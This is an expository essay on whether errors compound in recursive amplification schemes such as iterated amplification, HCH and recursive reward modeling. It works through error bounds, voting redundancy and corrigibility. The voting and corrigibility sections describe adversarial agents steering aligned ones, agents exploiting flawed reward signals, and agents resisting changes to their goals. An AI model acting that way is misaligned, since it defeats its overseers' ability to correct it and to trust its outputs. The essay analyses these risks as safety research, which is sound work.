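# Whether errors compound in recursive amplification

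## How recursive amplification works and where errors enter

Recursive amplification is a family of methods for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided. Training needs a signal that distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. In a game, the score provides this signal, and for many ordinary tasks a person can demonstrate what to do or pick the better of two attempts. Comparing two designs for a city's transit network has no such signal, because a person's judgement may be far from the best available and the real consequences take years to appear. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building the signal from answers to easier questions. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers into a reply. The assistants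 then train on the result and become able to help with harder questions.

In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI based the method on the assumption that someone who cannot do the whole task can still name its components and do very small instances directly. For example, nobody can oversee every detail of the security of a large computer network, but a person can look at one line of a log file and say whether it is suspicious.

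Recursive amplification is attractive for AI safety because nobody has to write down a goal for a powerful system to maximise. Instead, each assistant learns from a person working with slightly weaker assistants. If the first assistant is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its users intend, and every later step preserves that property, then the last and most capable assistant is also aligned. But each step can introduce a small error, and the scheme's success depends on keeping such errors small over many steps.

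### A novel in two rounds

The method alternates two operations, amplification and distillation. Amplification turns a fast, weak assistant into a slow, stronger system by letting a person call the assistant many times. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, a human H receives a question, poses a series of subquestions to copies of an agent X, and uses the answers to compose a reply. This combined system is written Amplify(H, X). In distillation, developers restore the speed by training a single model to predict the slow system's answers, so that one quick call can replace the many calls. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, presents the procedure as a loop around one line of pseudocode: A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

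In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a version of recursive amplification on whole novels. They started from GPT-3, a language model that could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while the books they trained on averaged over 100,000 words.

In round one there was no useful assistant yet, so the "amplified" system was just a person. Software cut each book into passages of around 600 tokens, a page or two of print. Labellers wrote short summaries of passages, and the model was trained to imitate them. Labellers then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and further training pushed the model towards the ones they preferred. The model could then summarise a passage of that length quickly and tolerably well.

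In the second round, that model summarised ten to thirteen consecutive passages, and a labeller wrote a summary of those summaries. With the model's help, the labeller could summarise several thousand words of the novel after reading only a few pages of text. The labeller's summaries became training data, from which the model learned to write longer-range summaries itself. Repeating the procedure on groups of these longer-range summaries produced a summary of the entire book, usually after one or two more steps.

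Wu and colleagues called their method a specific instance of iterated amplification, but they left out a full second distillation. That step would have produced a model that summarizes several thousand words of a novel in a single call. They omitted it because it required a model able to read much more text at once. As a result, their system has to work through the whole tree of passages for each new book.

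Errors enter during both amplification and distillation, and Christiano and colleagues observed both in a toy problem. The task was to find where a given item ends up after k repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. This can be split into finding where the item lands after half the repetitions, then finding where it lands after the other half. The trained agent X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, which is the loss from distillation. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than X was on questions one step shallower, because it needed several right answers from X to produce one of its own.

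Errors could also enter at a third point. To save the human's time, the team trained another model to imitate how H chose subquestions and combined answers, and most of X's training data came from that imitation. In these experiments a hand-written algorithm took the human's place, so the results contain no human mistakes. They show how errors pass through the system when the instructions for splitting the task are perfect.

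### HCH and recursive reward modeling

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) names the system that would result if distillation lost nothing and compute were unlimited. In this system, a man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting copies of himself, who may consult further copies. The resulting tree of people is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

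The recursion ends only if each copy passes on something easier than what it received. One commenter on the post gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh could prove only if he had three lemmas. He asks for those, and the copy who receives one of them asks for three smaller lemmas. Eventually the copies receive lemmas they can prove themselves, and they pass the proofs back up. Christiano conceded that if the questions do not get smaller, HCH is not uniquely defined, and some behaviours that satisfy the definition may be bad.

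The most direct form of the method aims at HCH. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term imitative amplification for repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human who has access to M. If the first model is useless, the human may consult two copies, and imitation is perfect, the model does the work of one person after the first round, three after the second, seven after the third, and 2ⁿ − 1 after n rounds. Each round of training thus corresponds to one level of the tree. Enthusiasts have large trees in mind. Asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had a day and ten queries, Christiano guessed something like getting from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days.

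Recursive reward modeling uses the assistants to help judge work instead of producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from ordinary reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict a user's evaluations and an agent trains to score well on those predictions. For hard tasks, agent A₁ learns from the user's unaided evaluations, and each later agent Aₖ learns from evaluations the user makes with help from agent Aₖ₋₁. The paper's example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the user relies on their work to judge the novel. The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues regarded it as an instance of iterated amplification with reward modeling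 in place of imitation. The book-summary project fits both descriptions, since the lower-level summaries help the labeller both write the next summary and judge it.

The two forms may handle errors differently. A model that imitates a flawed answer will roughly reproduce the flaw, while an agent trained to maximise a flawed score has an incentive to exploit the flaw. Leike and colleagues warned that if the user's evaluation leaves out some aspect of the task, the new agent might push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. A small omission by the assistant can then become a large defect in its successor, though this is less of a danger under pure imitation.

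### Levels, rounds, failures and distortions

"Depth" can mean the number of levels in a tree of calls or the number of rounds of training, and errors persist differently in each. A mistake inside a tree occurs in one call during one run, and it may disappear if the tree is run again with the book split at different points. Wu and colleagues found that moving the splits changed the final summaries considerably. A mistake introduced in a round of training is stored in the model's weights, so every later call repeats it wherever it applies, as does every model that learns from those calls.

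The type of error also matters. An error can be a failure, which is a simply bad answer such as a nonsensical summary or a false lemma, or a distortion, which is an answer that is slightly off. Wu and colleagues describe a distortion involving a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a request for "her hand in marriage".

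Readers can tell when a summary is incoherent, but nothing about the marriage proposal looks wrong from one level up. Labellers had no reason to look further, because the training procedure had them judge each summary against its direct input and not against the book. A higher-level summary that faithfully repeated the proposal would have counted as correct. The text shrinks by a factor of five to ten at each level, which removes most details of a passage and must remove many errors too, but a good summariser keeps an event as important as a marriage proposal.

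### If every failure is fatal

Suppose each call gives a bad answer with probability ε, the failure rate. If calls fail independently, the chance of at least one failure among n calls is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 9.6% for ten calls and 63% for a hundred.

The number of calls in a tree grows quickly with depth. A tree with three branches at every node and five levels below the root has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 calls. Even if each call has only a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 30%. For the tree of 1.1 billion person-days to have a 50% chance of running without a failure, the failure rate would have to be about one in 1.6 billion, which is lower than any human or existing model of a human can achieve.

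This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any single error makes the final answer wrong. Neither assumption is safe. Copies of one model may fail on the same questions. If they do, the chance of at least one failure in the tree is lower than the formula gives, but when failures occur, many occur together, and voting among the copies does not remove them.

Whether an error is fatal depends on the task. Wu and colleagues' trees had on average about 200 passages and 20 nodes directly above them, so roughly 220 calls before the last few steps. At a failure rate of 1%, about nine books in ten would have a bad summary somewhere in the tree. One bad passage summary out of 200 may barely affect the summary of a novel, whereas a single false lemma can invalidate a proof.

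### When errors grow and when they settle

A more useful description keeps track of how much error survives the passage from one level to the next. Let eₖ be the error at level k, counting upwards, and suppose that

eₖ₊₁ ≤ λeₖ + δ.

Here δ is the new error that each level adds, and λ is the factor by which existing error grows or shrinks from one level to the next. The inequality can describe levels in a tree or rounds of training, and e can be the probability of a failure or the size of a distortion. The values of λ and δ will differ between these cases. If the initial error is zero, the error after n levels is at most δ(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹).

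How fast the error bound grows with depth depends on λ. If λ is below 1, the bound never exceeds δ/(1 − λ), however deep the recursion goes. If λ is exactly 1, the bound is nδ, which grows linearly. If λ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. With a fresh error of 1% per level, the bounds are as follows:

| Levels | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
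| 5 | 1.9% | 5% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10% | 113% |

The bound of 113% at the tenth level doesn't limit the probability of error, so the system may be wrong every time. After two levels, the three cases are hard to tell apart, so an experiment with a shallow tree can look reassuring whichever case applies.

Suppose each node in a tree has b children, and a bad answer from one child spoils the parent's answer with probability p. Then λ is at most b × p. If every failure is fatal, p is 1 and λ is the number of branches. In the earlier example, with three branches and 364 calls, this gives a bound of 364 × 0.1% = 36%, a little above the exact figure of 30%. The novel trees had ten to thirteen children at the nodes just above the passages. To keep λ under 1 there, a bad passage summary would have to spoil the summary above it less than about one time in thirteen.

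Splitting a task more finely makes each piece easier, which should lower δ, but it also raises b, so the person combining the pieces must be less sensitive to any one of them. One proposal for lowering p is to have copies vote. Another is to build corrigible agents, which help their overseers find and correct mistakes, including mistakes in the agents' own preferences.

A shallow recursion can still work when λ is above 1. In the shuffling problem, each question needed two answers from the level below, and a wrong answer to either would normally ruin the result, so λ was about 2. The hardest questions were five levels deep, which multiplies the fresh error by 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. Across this and four other toy tasks, amplification still learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. Presumably the fresh error became small enough for a factor of 31 not to matter.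 At twenty levels, the factor would be about a million. In another of the tasks, finding the shortest path between two points in a network, the algorithm that played the human checked whether a proposed next step was adjacent to the starting point and returned a question mark if it wasn't. Such checks lower p where the task allows them.

The book project is a more realistic test, but its results are harder to interpret. Summaries of whole books were rated significantly lower than any of the individual steps, and Wu and colleagues concluded that errors at lower levels "compound at each composition task". Some error clearly does pass to higher levels, because further training on the passages alone generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. But quality would drop over three levels of composition in every column of the table, so the ratings do not show whether λ was above 1. The ratings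 for whole books and individual steps are also not quite comparable, because people who rated whole-book summaries had read the book, while those who rated a step judged it against its direct input.

Their difficulties with training, which also bear on δ, suggest that a round of training can add error as well as remove it. Whenever they improved the model, it produced somewhat different summaries at the lower levels, so the higher levels received inputs unlike those they had trained on. The mismatch was worst near the top of the tree. Training on the full tree did no better than training on the first small branch of it, and the last of the large full-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before.

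### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether the mistakes of the narrower agent Aₖ₋₁ lead to larger mistakes in the training of Aₖ, or whether developers can set up the process so that small mistakes shrink, for instance by using ensembles of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If error accumulation is bounded and reward modeling yields aligned agents, then in their view one can argue that the whole hierarchy is aligned, much as in a proof by induction.

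*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* has the structure of a proof by induction. The base case is that the first agent is aligned, and the inductive step is that an aligned agent helps produce an aligned successor, so all the agents are aligned. The inductive step requires amplification and distillation each to preserve alignment robustly. The reasoning is valid as long as the property that comes out of each step is the same one that went in.

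In practice, training can only produce an agent aligned to within some error e. The next step turns this into a successor aligned to within λe + δ, where λ scales the inherited error and δ is the error the step adds. This is a weaker guarantee whenever the error has grown. If each step preserves alignment with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, then ten steps preserve it with a probability of about 90% and a hundred steps with about 37%. Showing that a single step loses little alignment therefore doesn't show that the hundredth agent will be aligned.

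The argument can be repaired when λ is below 1. Take as the property to be preserved "the error is at most B", where B = δ/(1 − λ). If an agent satisfies it, the successor's error is at most λB + δ, which works out to exactly B. Nothing leaks, and the induction goes through to any depth. (Shrinking the fresh error would also do: if δ halves at every level, the total stays under twice its first value even with λ equal to 1.)

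The repaired argument still depends on two unproven assumptions, that B is tolerable and that λ stays below 1 at every level. With a fresh error of 1% and λ = 0.95, the ceiling on the error is 20%, and an agent that is wrong about its users' intentions a fifth of the time is too unreliable to build on. Leike and colleagues expected the user's share of the evaluation to shrink as k grows, with other agents handling more of the detail. People can measure λ at the shallow levels, where they can still check the answers themselves, but λ must also stay below 1 at the deep levels for the argument to work.

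## The case that redundancy can remove errors

A recursion can go deep only if a bad answer at one level usually doesn't spoil the answer above it. One safeguard is to do each piece of work several times and compare the results. Computers already use redundancy to correct errors, and the theory behind it is more than sixty years older than large language model agents. It is less clear that the theory, developed for circuits, also applies to agents that reason and negotiate.

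### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a large network can compute reliably when every part sometimes malfunctions. It can't without some form of correction. One of his examples was a memory unit that stores a single bit by circulating a signal. If each cycle has a 1% chance of flipping the bit, the bit has a 57% chance of being right after a hundred cycles and about a 50% chance after a thousand.

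His remedy was to run three identical machines on the same data and pass their results to a majority gate, which outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. Suppose each input is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. At least two of them are then wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gate is an unreliable part too, and with probability η it outputs the opposite of the majority. Its output is therefore wrong with probability

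η + (1 − 2η)(3p² − 2p³).

If the inputs are wrong 5% of the time and the gate malfunctions 1% of the time, the output is wrong about 1.7% of the time.

In a deep network, each stage's output becomes the next stage's input, so the final error depends on how it changes over many stages. If d is the inputs' advantage over a coin toss, their error rate is p = ½ − d, and each stage multiplies d by (1 − 2η)(1.5 − 2d²). A perfect gate would increase a slight advantage by about half, but the gate's own noise reduces that gain. At η = 1/6 the noise cancels the gain, because (1 − 2/6) × 1.5 = 1. If η is 1/6 or higher, the advantage shrinks at every stage and the output drifts towards a coin toss, however accurate the original inputs were. If η is below 1/6, a slight advantage grows and the error settles at a fixed level below ½.

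The threshold of 1/6 separates these two long-run outcomes. With gates that malfunction 20% of the time, inputs that are wrong 1% of the time lead to errors of 20%, 26%, 30% and 33% over the first four stages, on the way to 50%. With gates that malfunction 8% of the time, the error settles at about 11%, whether it began at 1% or at 40%. Below the threshold, extra depth stops making the result worse, but the error can still be too high to be useful, as with gates that malfunction 16% of the time, which hold it at 38%. With gates that malfunction 1% of the time, the error settles just above 1%, and a small departure from that level shrinks to about 6% of its size at each stage, so λ, the factor by which error passes from one level to the next, is about 0.06.

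Later work showed that the limit of 1/6 applies beyond this design. Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, studied formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. They proved that formulas built from three-input gates can compute reliably when each gate's failure probability is below 1/6, but not when it is 1/6 or higher. In a later paper with the same title, Evans and Pippenger (1998) found a threshold of about 8.9% for formulas made of one common type of two-input gate. The threshold therefore depends on the type of gate, and it can be lower for gates with fewer inputs.

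The limit of 1/6 applies when all three inputs ought to agree. A gate that computes something new receives three different messages, and an error in any of them can make its output wrong, so its error can be as high as η + 3p. To protect an arbitrary network, von Neumann put majority gates in front of the computing gates, and his proof then required η to be below 0.73%. Holding the final error to 2% required parts that malfunction at most 0.41% of the time. The construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of twenty steps would need about 3.5 billion parts, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

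His next design was different and used a bundle of many parallel lines to carry each message. Some parts of the network compute, which reduces the agreement among the lines in a bundle, and other parts restore it by taking majority votes. He had to shuffle the lines between stages because lines that branch from the same output are always right or wrong together, so a vote among them can't correct an error.

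### An approval vote among three agents

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a similar alternation for AI agents. The amplification step, which he called capability amplification, does the computing but lowers reliability, because each extra call is another chance to fail. He proposed restoring reliability with a second step, reliability amplification, which would turn an agent that usually works into one that works much more often.

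His definition concerns policies, which are rules for what an agent does in response to what it observes. An agent A is a distribution over policies, so each call on it draws one policy at random. A is ε-close to benign if it is within total variation distance ε of some distribution over benign policies. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. As a crude picture, each draw yields a single aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The task is to use copies of A, within a time limit such as a day, to implement a new agent A⁺ of similar capability whose distance from benign is much smaller than ε.

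This problem is harder than von Neumann's in one respect, because a faulty agent may do whatever causes the most harm, while a faulty gate only outputs the wrong bit. But the definition also makes the generous assumption that chance alone decides which copies are faulty.

Christiano's procedure draws three agents. They talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the proposals, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

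If all three agents are aligned, the outcome is aligned. The probability that two or more are adversarial is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%, and Christiano treated that case as lost but rare enough to ignore. Whether the meeting reduces errors therefore depends on the case of one adversarial agent and two aligned ones, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would select the bad one a third of the time, for an overall failure rate of ε, the same as for a single agent. To improve on that, the aligned agents must recognise each other, or recognise good actions, better than chance.

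Suppose the group adopts the bad proposal with probability q in this situation. The new failure rate is then about 3qε + 3ε². If ε is 1% and q is 1/3, the rate stays at about 1%. It falls to 0.32% if q is 1/10, and to 0.03% if q is zero. Christiano's best case is q = 0, which reduces the failure rate from ε to O(ε²), meaning at most a constant times ε². He thought it more likely that the vote would cut ε by a constant factor, and hoped the factor would be large. A modest factor can still be useful because groups can repeat the procedure. If three groups of three hold a further vote with q still at 1/10, the failure rate drops from 0.32% to about 0.1%.

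The aligned agents don't all have to propose the same thing, as long as they can judge one another's proposals. *Odds Law* (2026) develops this idea into an analogue of the circuit threshold that depends on the quality of a checker instead of a gate. A checker's quality is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely it is to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, giving odds of 19 to 1, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The odds that an accepted answer is right are then nine times higher, at 171 to 1, so about 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, by Watts and Sokol, applies a related method to language models, in which several checkers vote on an output and the system generates a new one until enough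 of them approve.

These calculations assume that the checkers are not fooled by the same errors. *Odds Law* also warns that optimisation pressure makes checkers less reliable if they are not robust. This matters when the checkers' approval becomes the training signal for the next model.

### Ten calls with a vote before each

An ordinary tree of calls has no redundancy because each call works on a different part of the task. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models such a tree as a set of findings, each of which starts at one leaf and reaches the top only if every summary on its single path keeps it. The paper reports that, in records of research agents, when a search returned a single result, the agent's next turn mentioned it only 57% of the time. Some of the omitted results were presumably irrelevant, but if a relevant one is lost, another branch may not supply it,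 so developers have to add redundancy deliberately.

Suppose that each level of a tree makes ten calls and that one wrong answer ruins the result. Before using any answer, the system asks three independent copies and takes the majority, and the counting never fails. A vote turns a failure rate of ε into 3ε² − 2ε³, and all ten majorities have to be right, so the failure rate one level up is

1 − (1 − 3ε² + 2ε³)¹⁰.

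Applying the formula repeatedly gives the following rates:

| Failure rate of a single call | After 1 level | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, without votes | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1%, with votes | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% | under 0.0001% |
| 3%, with votes | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 4%, with votes | 4.6% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 23% |
| 5%, with votes | 7.0% | 13% | 39% | 98% |

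The threshold is near 3.5% because ten votes fail with a probability of roughly 30ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/30. Agents with failure rates of 3% and 4% would look much the same in a test of one level, but after four levels the second fails about fifty times as often as the first.

This threshold applies to the starting failure rate, while von Neumann's applies to the noise in the vote itself. Both constraints apply in practice. If each majority vote also has a small chance of introducing an error of its own, then in this example the error can settle at a low level only if that chance is below about one in 1,200. A program that counts identical answers can easily meet this standard, but it is demanding for a discussion among agents.

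Increasing the vote to a majority of five raises the threshold to about 11% and reduces a 5% failure rate to 1.2% at the first level. If the votes are counted without error and the agents' errors are independent, enough voters can correct the errors of any agent that is right more than half the time.

Redundancy requires extra calls. With a majority of three, each level needs thirty calls instead of ten. A tree with three levels of calls therefore makes 27,000 calls at the bottom instead of 1,000, and a tree with six makes 729 million instead of one million. This is the same tripling per step that von Neumann thought impractical. Distillation avoids most of this growth. If developers train a fast model on the voted answers after every round, each round needs only thirty calls to the current model instead of ten, however many rounds there are. However, each distillation can add errors that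 no vote has removed.

### When one decision commits the next

Voting is harder to apply to a series of connected decisions. Suppose three aligned agents are writing a large program together. Each proposes a first file that fits a design it has in mind. The group chooses one file, but only the agent that proposed it knows the rest of the design. If that agent later fails, the other two cannot continue, and if they just follow its lead, the group is no more reliable than a single agent.

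Christiano concluded that the group must be able to develop a shared state that serves the same purpose as any private plan or understanding one agent could develop alone. This is a stronger ability than recognising a good action, and it lets any member continue from the shared state when another fails. It would also be enough for each pair of agents to be able to build such a state, provided that the third could arbitrate if there were a later failure. He presented this as a property that the scheme depends on, and did not show that agents would have it.

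When the state is easy to share and every step has a checkable answer, a much longer sequence needs only modestly more model calls per step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, studied tasks in which an agent commits to each of n steps before taking the next, and later steps do not reveal a wrong commitment. Keeping the chance of any mistake below f by repeated sampling at each step requires a total number of calls proportional to n × log(n/f). If f is 1%, going from a thousand steps to a million raises the number of calls per step by only 60%. A perfect checker at every step would remove the logarithmic factor. The result supports redundancy for long calculations, but it does not solve Christiano's problem, in which three agents have good but incompatible plans.

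### Paying for reliability with capability

Christiano expected reliability amplification to make the system less capable, because agents spend time on debate and voting instead of the task. Capability amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable. Alternating the two is useful only if the resulting agent is both more capable and more reliable than the original.

Suppose one round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the agent's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′. One round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and subtracts Δ from capability. Christiano's condition for a net gain is

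Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The logarithms are there because changes in failure rate multiply from round to round, while changes in capability add. The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained.

Suppose a round of capability amplification adds one unit of capability and multiplies the failure rate by ten, while a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by three and reduces capability by 0.3 units. In base-10 logarithms, the left side of the condition is 1/1 = 1 and the right side is 0.3/0.477 = 0.63, so the condition holds. Two capability rounds followed by five reliability rounds make the agent half a unit more capable and reduce its failure rate to 100/243, or about 41%, of the original. If each reliability round instead reduced capability by 0.5 units, the right side would be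 1.05. Restoring the agent's reliability would then remove slightly more capability than it had gained, so no number of rounds could make it more capable without also raising its failure rate.

If a vote reduces ε to something like 3ε², the condition becomes easier to meet as ε falls. The vote divides the failure rate by about 33 when ε is 1%, and by about 333 when ε is 0.1%. Suppose it takes two capability rounds to recover the capability lost to the vote, and that together they multiply the failure rate by 100. The vote and the two rounds would then raise a failure rate of 1% to about 3%, but lower a failure rate of 0.1% to about 0.03%. Christiano thought that with a reduction of this kind, the plan was almost guaranteed to work if the initial failure rate was small enough. The reliability of the human and of the training process still limits how small ε can be, and if that minimum is too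 high, the plan can't get started.

He judged the general condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He also required the whole procedure to be efficient enough to serve as a reward function during training, which limits how many copies can take part in each vote.

### Where agents differ from circuits

A circuit that computes the same sum three times can compare the results because there is only one right answer. Many questions put to an AI system have many acceptable answers. Christiano gave an extreme example of the problem this causes, in which there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of the agent picks among all 100 at random. If the copies with good answers are completely unable to agree, no procedure can distinguish the bad answer from the good ones or bring the failure rate below 1%.

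The reverse situation, where there is a single right value and the wrong answers scatter, is much easier. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which models when several agents do better than one, notes that the most common answer can then be right even when most answers are wrong. In Christiano's example the good answers scatter, and an approval vote helps only to the extent that agents can recognise good answers they would not have given themselves.

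The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. A malicious superintelligence will probably get its way in a discussion with two friendly humans, although it has only one vote. Even if the two aligned agents never accept a terrible proposal, the adversary can influence which of their own proposals wins. They can counteract this by favouring the better action if the adversary is about as capable as they are, but a much cleverer one can steer them towards failures too subtle for them to foresee. Voting also makes it more likely that an adversary is present, because the chance that at least one of three agents is adversarial is about 3ε, where ε is the chance for a single agent. Christiano therefore acknowledged that his scheme fails outright against powerful adversaries.

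Finally, redundancy leaves each agent less time to think, because an agent in a group has to choose an action, defend it and criticise the alternatives within the same time limit. By contrast, triplicating a circuit takes three times the hardware but does not make any copy worse at its job. Christiano did not know whether one could offset the effect of having less time.

For a single step, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares the error floors of longer thinking and voting, meaning the lowest error rate each method can approach. An agent that thinks longer approaches an error rate that further thought won't improve, while a vote among more samples approaches the rate at which the samples fail together. Given a large enough budget, the method with the lower floor is better. In one illustrative case, a ledger transaction has a 5.5% failure rate and the correlation between samples is 0.12. If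 a shared shock causes the dependence between samples, voting can reduce the error rate to 0.7%. Whatever form the dependence takes, a large enough vote is better than longer thinking if the agent's own floor is above 3.1%.

### Failures that depend on the question

The first comment under Christiano's essay objects to an assumption behind everything above, that an agent has only a small chance of failure on any given input. If the agent is likely to fail on certain questions, voting makes it more likely to fail on them. A majority vote among three attempts turns a 60% chance of a wrong answer into 65%, and a 90% chance into 97%.

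An average failure rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of a long list of test questions. The first has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers any question, while the second always fails on the same 1% of questions and never on the rest. A test that asks each question once would measure about the same failure rate for both. Taking the majority answer from three attempts at each question cuts the first model's failure rate to 0.03% but leaves the second's at 1%.

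Voting does not remove failures that every copy shares, so they still compound in a deep tree. If a model always fails on the same 0.1% of questions, and a tree's questions fall among these at random, then a tree of a thousand calls has a 63% chance of including at least one failure, however many copies vote. Rerunning the whole tree with the same questions produces the same failures. Copies that divide the task differently might avoid them, but the benefit then comes from the variety of questions rather than the number of copies.

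The commenter considered a possible reply, that reliability amplification may be meant to guard against agents becoming incorrigible, which might not depend on the question if it is a matter of motivation. But the commenter couldn't see why motivation would fail at random rather than in response to something the agent had read. And if the first agents handle only inputs so small that they always stay corrigible, the vote has no failure probability to reduce.

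Christiano's definition already excludes these cases, because a policy counts as benign only if it is benign on every input. He assigned inputs that reliably cause failure to a separate problem, security amplification. This keeps the argument valid but narrows it considerably. Voting can remove errors that occur by chance in some copies and not others. A trained model with fixed weights and no randomness gives the same answer to a question every time, so voting among its copies removes no errors. Developers have to introduce differences by sampling different chains of reasoning, varying the question or training separate models, and how often the resulting errors still coincide is an empirical question. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), for example, describes a system that discards overly long or badly formatted answers, on the hypothesis that these are signs of errors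 that several samples share.

The need for reliability amplification depends on the training method. Christiano considered it completely necessary for imitation-based schemes, since reliability would otherwise fall with every round. Pure reinforcement learning has some built-in protection. If an overseer's judgement fails 1% of the time, the expected reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) changes by only 0.01, so the agent should still avoid actions that the overseer normally scores very low. But real training is imperfect, so the agent may keep a small chance of making a bad decision, and further amplification can make that chance too large.

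Christiano believed that capability amplification is a plausible strategy for building aligned agents if reliability amplification works. If reliability amplification works badly, he wrote, cascading failures "could well be a fatal problem" for attempts to compose a powerful aligned agent from weak aligned ones.

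## The case that errors correct themselves

Voting among copies of an agent can't correct a distortion in what the agent is trying to achieve, because every copy shares it. If each model in a recursion helps to build the next, such a distortion could persist or grow in every round. Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that it could also shrink if the agents are corrigible, because each will try to make its successor better aligned than itself.

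### Designing a successor

Suppose training produces an assistant that gives slightly too little weight to its overseer's privacy, and the assistant then helps design a more capable successor. An agent will generally prefer successors that share its preferences, so the successor inherits the distortion. If the successor also fails to pass on its values accurately, the next agent may be even further off.

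A corrigible assistant with the same slightly wrong picture of the overseer prefers a successor that shares the overseer's preferences. However rough its picture of her, it can tell that she would want the picture to become more accurate, so it has a reason to ask her about doubtful cases and to leave her able to change the design. Christiano concluded that a neighbourhood of starting points, which he called a basin of attraction, leads to the same result. He contrasted walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide the walker back to the path.

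In the recurrence eₖ₊₁ ≤ λeₖ + δ, this means that λ is below 1 as long as the error is smaller than some radius r. Fresh error, δ, can still push an agent out of the basin, and agents are guaranteed to stay inside only if δ is at most (1 − λ)r. Suppose r is 10%, the first agent's error is 8% and each round adds 1%. If each agent removes half of the error it inherits, the error falls to 5%, then to 3.5%, and settles at 2%. If each removes only a twentieth, the error rises, and the fourth successor is outside the basin. Christiano didn't estimate these quantities and described his argument as "not at all formal".

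The argument also needs a first agent that is corrigible. People usually doubt this is possible because an agent with almost any goal has an incentive to stop people from changing that goal. Christiano's answer was to build act-based agents, which act on the overseer's short-term preferences. For example, she wants the agent to tell her the truth and to turn off when she presses the off button. The agent doesn't need an accurate model of her to predict these preferences. In *Act based agents*, Christiano noted that even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that users don't approve of being killed.

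Corrigibility is much more fragile when it depends on an agent sharing its overseer's long-term values. The agent then accepts correction only because it expects correction to serve those values. If its values differ slightly from the overseer's, it may come to see her corrections as an obstacle, and the two become adversaries.

Corrigibility may also be simpler than human values, which is another reason to expect a large target. Davis (2026), in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, suggests that "let yourself be steered by your creator" is a less arbitrary instruction than the long list of things humans want, from friendship to sweets. A simple principle may be easier to learn approximately, but that alone doesn't show that an approximate version will improve.

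### Ignoring slight drift

Christiano needed self-correction to make the argument by induction work. He had wanted each agent to pass on the property of being "benign", meaning that an agent optimises in accordance with its users' preferences. But agents can be more or less benign, so small losses could add up over many rounds.

If corrigible agents manage slight drift themselves, developers can ignore it and count only the events that destroy corrigibility. This justifies treating an agent as either benign or not, as the voting calculations did. Christiano decided he should have used corrigibility as the property in the induction all along. A good enough definition might then suffice, because the agents would help improve it. He applied the same reasoning to amplification, where the values of a system of many agents may drift from those of its members. He expected the combined system to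 keep trying to correct this drift unless it was large enough to disrupt corrigibility.

He acknowledged that an agent can learn corrigible reasoning and still fail on unusual inputs, as any learned system can, and that its corrigibility does not adequately protect against such failures. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. A failure while an agent is helping to build its successor is especially dangerous, because it could put the successor outside the basin in a single step.

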